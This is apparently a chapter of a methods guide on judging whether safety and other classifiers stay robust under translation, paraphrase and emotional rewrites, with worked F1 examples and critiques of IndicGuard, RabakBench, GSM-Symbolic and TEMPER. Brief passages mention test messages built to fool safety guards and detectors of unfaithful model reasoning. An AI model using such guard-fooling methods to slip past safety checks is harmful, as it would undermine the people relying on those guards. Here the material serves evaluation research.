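A test on translated messages shows how a classifier handles the output of a translation program. People who write in Hindi or Tamil misspell words, mix in English and often use Latin letters, and a translation program produces little of this. These writers also cover different topics from those in the messages that were translated.

Bramhecha and colleagues used Google Translate to build most of their IndicGuard test, which has 1,964 items per language. The published F1 gap of 0.012 has no confidence interval. If their F1 varies about as much as accuracy does, the interval for the English score alone is about ±0.014. Pairing the items would narrow the interval for the gap, but calculating by how much would require the item-by-item predictions.

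Their results for separate groups of items allow a closer look. The table gives F1 on user messages, with the Indic averages calculated from the scores for the ten languages, so the overall gap is 0.011 and not the published 0.012:

| Test items | English | Average of ten Indic languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.872 | 0.867 | 0.005 |
| Culture-adapted | 0.847 | 0.851 | −0.004 |
| Jailbreak | 0.951 | 0.919 | 0.032 |
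| All | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.011 |

The culture-adapted items concern subjects such as religion, caste and social identity in India. Averaged over all eleven languages, F1 on these items was 0.852 for user messages and 0.825 for the replies to them, compared with 0.867 and 0.869 on generic items. These lower scores do not necessarily mean that translated English tests exaggerate how well the guard works in India.

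The scores support a weaker conclusion, that performance depends on the subject as well as the language. F1 on the culture-adapted user messages fell in English too, by 0.025, so these items are harder in every language. Their source text was Hindi, and Google Translate produced the versions in the other nine Indic languages, so the low scores in those nine don't come from text that anyone wrote in the language of the test. The paper doesn't explain where the English versions came from. A test translated from English contains mainly the subjects in the English original. There is also some sign of an interaction between subject and language in the replies, where the gap grows from 0.006 on generic items to 0.016 on culture-adapted ones.

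Bramhecha and colleagues also tested IndicGuard on prompts from another source, the English test XSTest, and reported that it never flagged a safe prompt. That perfect score seems to rest on a single prompt. They report that IndicGuard was correct on 100% of safe prompts, 58.57% of unsafe prompts and 58.67% overall. With XSTest's 450 prompts, these figures are consistent only if one prompt counted as safe and 449 as unsafe. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so something probably went wrong with the labels.

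To claim that a classifier works in a language, an evaluator needs messages that speakers of the language wrote and labelled. These messages are not paired with the originals, so the translated test, which holds the content fixed, is still useful alongside them.

### Cues that survive the transformation

A classifier may get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose that in the worked example 160 of the 200 positives contain a web link, and so do 40 of the 800 negatives. A program that flags every message with a link would have 160 true positives, 40 false positives and 40 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.800. Translation leaves links unchanged, so the program would have the same F1 on the translated messages. The gap would be zero, with no flips and an interval of almost no width.

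On messages from a new source, where a fifth of the positives and a fifth of the negatives contain links, the same program would have 40 true positives, 160 false positives and 160 misses, and its F1 would fall to 0.20. The paired test couldn't have revealed this drop, even with more items from the original source, because the transformation left the links unchanged.

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *SIFT*. They study detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If a genuine and a sham process respond identically to every test in a set, no detector that uses only those responses can tell them apart, because identical inputs to the detector must give identical outputs. For a classifier, this means that a transformation can expose a misleading cue only if it changes that cue.

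An evaluator who suspects that the classifier relies on a cue can therefore change that cue, in this case by removing links from positives and adding them to negatives. If F1 falls sharply, the classifier was relying on the links. This test works only for cues that someone has thought of.

Another check is to make small changes that should alter the correct label. Mohammad and colleagues require a good detector to keep its prediction when the correct label stays the same and to change it when the label changes. A classifier that relies on links would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

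Some versions of Golsefid's maths problems contain an impossible premise, which a correct response should point out. OpenAI's o4-mini kept nearly all its accuracy under paraphrasing, noise and new formatting that left the correct answer unchanged. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini each recognized only 7% to 8% of the impossible premises, and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Stability under harmless changes therefore did not show that a model had checked whether the problem made sense.

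### Whether a good score already implies stability

Mohammad and colleagues argue that good performance does not guarantee stable predictions, and they derive a lower bound on the rate at which verdicts change.

Let m be the distance between an item's score and the threshold. Suppose a transformation shifts some irrelevant feature, such as the length of the text, by an amount Δ, and that this moves the score by γΔ. An item can flip only if it lies within γ|Δ| of the threshold. If the shift is equally likely to go up or down, half of those items move towards the threshold, so

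share of changed verdicts ≥ ½ × P(|m| ≤ γ|Δ|).

If m has a normal distribution centred on the threshold and every shift has a magnitude of half m's standard deviation, the bound is about 19%. The argument assumes that the score responds in proportion to small shifts, and that shifts are symmetric around zero and independent of m. AUROC depends on how the scores rank all the items and doesn't determine how many lie near the threshold, so two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different rates of changed verdicts.

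The symmetry assumption often fails. If a translation lowers nearly all the scores, most flips are from positive to negative and the classifier loses true positives, which tends to lower F1. When the shifts are symmetric, the flips largely cancel, so the theorem covers the case where a small F1 gap is the weakest evidence of robustness.

Mohammad and colleagues also describe the flip rate as independent of accuracy. This goes too far, because flips can't outnumber the total errors in the two conditions. A classifier with 99% accuracy in both conditions can flip on at most 2% of the items. The 19% flip rate in their example would require an error rate of at least 9.5% in one of the conditions. They can fairly say that accuracy in the native condition alone doesn't limit the flips.

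They had also predicted that transformations would change more than 25% of verdicts, beyond the changes from random variation between runs. The figure was only 7.4% for their own detector and 5.0% for one of the existing detectors. More than 80% of the instability came from random variation.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, arguing that robustness emerges once a model masters a task and that researchers could put less effort into measuring it separately. Their main evidence is the finding described earlier that performance accounts for 92.4% of the variation in how consistently models answer different versions of a question.

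Some of that relationship is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right has few chances to be inconsistent. But on film reviews, models with 95% to 97% accuracy were consistent on 81% to 94% of the items. They would have been consistent on only 33% to 54% if their errors had fallen at random across the versions. The errors were concentrated on the same few reviews, so most of the other predictions were stable.

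The 92.4% comes from comparing six very different tasks, from film reviews to graduate-level science, so it is weaker evidence about two classifiers for the same task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models differed by one point in performance, but one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the other on 56%. With 100 questions, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Similarly, in Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 8B had almost the same accuracy on the original questions (78.6% and 78.5%), but adding quotation marks at each end lowered Claude's accuracy by 1.9 points and Qwen's by 16.5.

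The two studies also disagree about whether the kind of change matters. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that it had only a minor effect on performance and treat the changes as interchangeable sources of noise. Their changes were light, such as paraphrases and tabs in place of spaces, while the typing errors in Brittlebench could affect about half the words. This difference in strength probably explains much of the disagreement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusion to light changes that preserve meaning, and tested no closed models.

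High native performance is therefore a good reason to expect a small gap under light changes, and it makes a small measured gap easier to believe. It is much weaker evidence of a small gap under strong changes or on text from a new source, so the evaluator still has to measure the loss in those cases.

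## Finding out what caused a large gap

A large F1 gap does not necessarily mean that the classifier is fragile. If the gap is 0.10 and its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.13, F1 really is lower on the transformed items, but the transformation may have changed some correct labels, or the two sets of items may differ in other ways. The native F1 may have been too high because the classifier saw the test items in training, or the classifier's output scores may have fallen below a fixed threshold. It's best to check the labels first, because every later comparison depends on them.

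### Whether the correct label changed

A paraphrase can make an abusive message harmless by turning a threat into a joke, and a translation can do so by losing the one word that made the message abusive. Suppose this happens to 10 of the 160 positives that the classifier catches in the worked example, and it correctly stops flagging them. By the old labels, it now has 150 true positives, 40 false positives and 50 misses, so its F1 falls from 0.80 to 300/390 = 0.77 even though it was right about all ten items.

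Correcting the labels only in the transformed condition leaves a small gap. F1 becomes 300/380 = 0.79, because that condition has lost ten easy positives but still has the 80 errors. Dropping the ten items from both conditions gives an F1 of 0.79 in each, so the gap is zero.

Wrong labels can also hide a drop in F1. If the classifier kept flagging the ten harmless messages, they would count as true positives under the old labels and F1 would stay at 0.80. Under the correct labels, the classifier would have ten more false positives and an F1 of 0.77.

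The remedy is to have people relabel the transformed items, starting with the losses. They should also relabel a random sample of the rest, because a classifier's prediction doesn't flip when it wrongly keeps flagging an item. The annotators should see native and transformed texts in mixed order, without the old labels or the predictions. The native texts provide a baseline, since annotators will dispute some old labels even when the text hasn't changed. If they reject 5% of the native labels and 6% of the transformed ones, the transformation probably accounts for only about one percentage point of the rejections.

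Relabeling a sample can be enough to rule out a large effect. If annotators relabel a random 100 of the 200 positives and change none, the other 100 probably contain at most four labels they would change, and four could lower F1 by about 0.012.

For translated text, the annotators should speak the target language and judge the translation on its own. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta of toxicity detection in 17 languages, warns that toxicity labels depend on cultural norms and may change from one language to another.

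Evaluators can also measure how well people do the classifier's task, using people who didn't set the labels. Suppose the classifier's F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If human F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.85 on the same items, much of the classifier's loss may come from text that has become ambiguous or unreadable. If human F1 stays at 0.93, the classifier is missing information that people can still find in the text.

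Poor translation is unlikely to explain all of WildGuard's fall from 78.89 to 2.32 in the Tamil results described earlier. Chua and colleagues carried the Singlish safety labels over to the translations, and raters gave the machine translations into Tamil an average of 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for human ones. (Only two people rated the Tamil, and there were only 20 human translations.) Some labels may well be wrong for the translated messages. But for translation to explain the whole fall, nearly all of the roughly 1,030 unsafe messages would have to have become harmless.

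A guard that flagged every message would get an F1 of about 87, because 76.6% of the messages are unsafe. That is higher than the four-language average of any of the 13 guards in the study. Qwen3Guard's score of 83.26 on the same Tamil text therefore doesn't show that the harmful content survived.

### Judging whether the meaning survived

Relabelling thousands of items is expensive, so many researchers use a program or a language model to check whether a rewrite means the same as the original. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) used both, along with human reviewers. They rewrote 900 maths and science problems in six emotional tones and measured the accuracy (not F1) of 18 language models. One program checked that every number and quantity word was still there. This check misses changes in how the numbers relate, such as "3 apples per basket" becoming "3 baskets of apples".

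The program that wrote the emotional versions had an adjustable weight, and higher weights gave stronger emotion and less faithful text. The table shows how often each check accepted the rewrites. The model judge and the crowd workers saw the same 20 rewrites at each weight:

| Emotion weight | Number check | Model judge | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 66.5% | 10% | 83% |
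| 400 | 0.2% | 0% | 38% |

At a weight of 400, the rewrites were incoherent, but crowd workers still judged them mathematically equivalent to the originals in 38% of their answers. Human judgments therefore can't be assumed to be correct, and a few obviously broken rewrites are worth including to check which workers are paying attention.

Model judges reject some rewrites that preserve the meaning and accept some that alter it. When Dokme and colleagues had a second model review the rewrites that the first judge had rejected, it overturned about 54% of the rejections. Tran (2026) tested a judge for *perturber*, a library of 68 text changes, using some changes meant to preserve the meaning and others meant to alter it. On average, the judge rated 67% of the meaning-preserving changes and 15% of the meaning-altering ones as equivalent. These rates are rough because they come from only six source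 texts. The judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". It also rejected many changes to individual characters that left the text easy for a person to read.

Rejecting readable text is a particular problem in a robustness test because the judge and the classifier may have trouble with the same unusual spellings. If they do, filtering by the judge removes the items that would have shown the classifier's weakness. Tran also measured how many characters each change altered, because a judge will approve a "paraphrase" that is almost identical to the original.

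### Whether the items are comparable

Pairing makes this check unnecessary, but many of the largest published gaps are between scores on two different test sets. Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's average F1 of 86.1 on standard English benchmarks with its average of 47.27 across the Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions of their own test set, RabakBench. WildGuard's Singlish score is 7 points below its English average, and most of the other 32 points come from Malay and Tamil.

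Even the 7 points may not come from the language, because RabakBench differs from the English benchmarks in other ways:

| Feature | In RabakBench | Likely effect on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 293 of the 1,341 messages came from a search for texts that fool existing guards | Lowers it |
| Prevalence | 76.6% of messages are unsafe | Raises it, if the English benchmarks have a smaller share |
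| Definition of unsafe | Covers socially unacceptable language, including swearing about a long queue | Lowers it for guards with a narrower definition |
| Labels | Majority vote of three language models | Unclear |

The search for difficult messages also makes the comparison between guards less fair. It targeted five guards, and Chua and colleagues then tested four of them on the messages it found. WildGuard was not a target, so the search probably lowered its score less than the scores of those four.

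The comparison between Singlish and its translations is much better evidence of a language effect because it uses the same messages in each language. A standard English version of those 1,341 messages would allow the same comparison with English.

The way items are selected can create a gap even when researchers try hard to match them. In a well-known 2019 case, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original procedure. They tried to match the difficulty of the two sets using the share of human annotators who agreed that an image fitted its label. The accuracy (not F1) of image classifiers was still 11 to 14 points lower on the new set.

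In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that each share came from a small number of annotators, so some images got a high share by luck. Choosing images by these noisy shares let in photographs that were harder than their shares suggested. After correcting for this, the team estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point gap remained unexplained.

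The same bias can arise when an evaluator keeps the paraphrases with the highest scores from a noisy judge. Some of them score high by luck, so on average the chosen paraphrases are less faithful than their scores suggest.

### Whether the classifier had seen the test items

A classifier that saw some of the test items in training may recognize them in their native form. Suppose 40 of the 200 positives in the worked example were in its training data, and it catches all 40 but only 120 (75%) of the other 160. If the transformation makes the 40 unrecognizable, the classifier will catch about 75% of them too, so true positives will fall to 150 and F1 to 0.77. F1 would also be about 0.77 on newly collected native items, because the classifier handles transformed text as well as unfamiliar native text. The gap therefore measures how much memorization inflated the native score.

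*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested for this kind of inflation. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. For 21 of 25 language models, accuracy (not F1) on the original problems was more than one standard deviation above the average for the new versions. The researchers suggested memorization as one explanation and concluded that the models were not reasoning formally.

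The significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* treated the score on the original problems as exact. With 100 problems and an accuracy of 80%, that score has a standard error of 4 points, and writing more new versions of the problems doesn't reduce it. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) gives 95% intervals for the original scores. For Llama3-8B and GPT-4o, the scores on all 50 new sets fell within these intervals. A later version of *GSM-Symbolic* accepts that its results would not be significant under a two-sample test, but argues that extensive testing would add little to its main point.

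A two-sample test is too cautious here, because each new problem shares a template with an original. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and analyzed the results with a method that allows each template its own difficulty and resamples whole templates in the bootstrap. Only 8 of the 20 changes were significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons. They also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

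One template shows how larger numbers could matter. The original problem involves 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts article estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% of the time with the new ones. The model lost 5.9 points on the full benchmark, so harder arithmetic could explain most of that loss if other templates are similar. For Llama3-8B, the estimated difference is only 0.8 points.

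The re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues weakens the case for a general loss, but with only 100 templates it could easily have missed moderate losses in the other 12 models.

Ran and colleagues avoided the arithmetic problem in their environmental science test by having the models write programs for a computer to run, so awkward numbers made the calculation no harder. They paired 346 of the original textbook problems with versions that had new numbers, and all 436 with paraphrases. Across 16 model configurations, accuracy (not F1) on the originals ranged from 2.6 points lower to 2.9 points higher than on the versions with new numbers, and from 3.7 points lower to 1.8 points higher than on the paraphrases.

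The 95% intervals for the comparison with new numbers have half-widths of 1.0 to 4.2 points, with a median of 2.0. Ran and colleagues therefore call their result a bounded null, meaning that the comparison would miss an advantage from familiarity of less than about two points. The bound is looser for some models. The interval for Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning runs from −2.4 to 5.9 points, so that model could have a substantial advantage on familiar problems.

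Changing a problem's numbers tests for memorization better than paraphrasing it, because a memorized answer is still correct after a paraphrase. It also allows a more direct check of whether models give the original answer to the changed problem. Of 10,430 wrong answers to problems with new numbers, 173 repeated the original answer. On one problem, 12 models repeated it. But removing all 32 problems with any sign of leakage reduced one of the largest gaps, for Kimi K2.6 with reasoning, only from 2.3 to 2.2 points. Checking for the original answer works poorly for a classifier with two labels, because a memorized label can't be distinguished from any other error.

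### Whether the scores only slipped below the threshold

If a transformation lowers all the scores but keeps their order, F1 at a fixed threshold falls while AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, stays the same. *Translate, then Detect* uses AUROC throughout to avoid choosing a threshold.

To see how the comparison works, suppose the scores in the worked example follow two bell curves with the same spread, one for positives and one for negatives. One transformation lowers every score by 0.7 standard deviations. Another lowers only the positives' scores, by 0.5:

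| Condition | True positives | False positives | F1, native threshold | AUROC | Best F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| All scores lower | 111 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Only positives' scores lower | 127 | 40 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The two transformations cause almost the same loss at the native threshold. Lowering the threshold restores F1 completely if all the scores fell, but recovers very little if only the positives' scores fell, because the classifier has then become worse at telling the two classes apart.

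The sizes of the AUROC and F1 gaps are not comparable. In the last row, AUROC falls by 0.04 while F1 falls by 0.11, so a small change in AUROC doesn't mean the threshold caused the loss in F1. The evaluator should put a paired bootstrap interval on the AUROC gap and check how much F1 recovers with a threshold tuned on separate items. Neither check is possible for a guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe".

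Applying a different threshold may be easy for translated messages, because a program can detect their language. It's much harder for paraphrases, which the operator can't tell apart from native text.

### A loss that remains

If the gap persists on relabelled pairs, on text the classifier wasn't trained on, and in AUROC, the classifier is worse on the transformed text. The evidence for fragility is stronger if the gap grows as the changes become more severe and a harmless rewrite has little effect.

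Dokme and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions with their emotional rewrites, although they measured accuracy instead of F1. Paraphrases of similar length without the emotion changed accuracy by about one point, in no consistent direction. They also used a program, which had no access to the originals, to turn the emotional versions back into neutral ones. For 12 open models, average accuracy on GSM8K was 78.6% on the originals, 73.5% on the emotional versions and 77.4% on the neutralized ones. Neutralizing the emotional versions could hardly have recovered so much of the lost accuracy if they had been missing essential information.

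For six frontier models the same averages were 96.5%, 94.2% and 95.0%, so only about a third of the loss came back. Neutralizing changed the meaning in about 2% of cases, nearly as large as the loss itself, so the check is not precise enough for the strongest models.

Memorization is harder to rule out because GSM8K is public. The paraphrases may keep so much of the original wording that a model could still recognize a problem it had memorized. In the published example, the paraphrase mainly adds words such as "steadily" and "promptly" to the original sentences. The neutralized versions are a better control because their wording differs more.

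Losses also grew with the emotion weight. The table gives the average loss for four models, counting only the rewrites that passed the checks of meaning:

| Emotion weight | Rewrites kept, of 5,400 | Rejected as broken | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5,400 | About 1% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5,116 | 5.3% | 6.5 |
| 40 | 4,175 | 22.7% | 13.8 |
| 70 | 3,302 | 38.9% | 17.5 |

(At the lowest weight, the researchers replaced broken rewrites instead of dropping them.)

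Fragility would produce this pattern, but so would undetected broken rewrites. At the higher weights, a second model rather than a person reviewed the first judge's rejections. The published counts imply that, across the five higher weights, roughly 18% to 29% of the rewrites kept had been rejected by the first judge and accepted by the second. If the first judge was right about most of these, they could account for much of the loss. Recomputing the losses without any rewrite that either judge rejected would show how much of the increase remains. The loss of 2.8 points at the lowest weight is more reliable, because people reviewed every rewrite that the judge flagged there.
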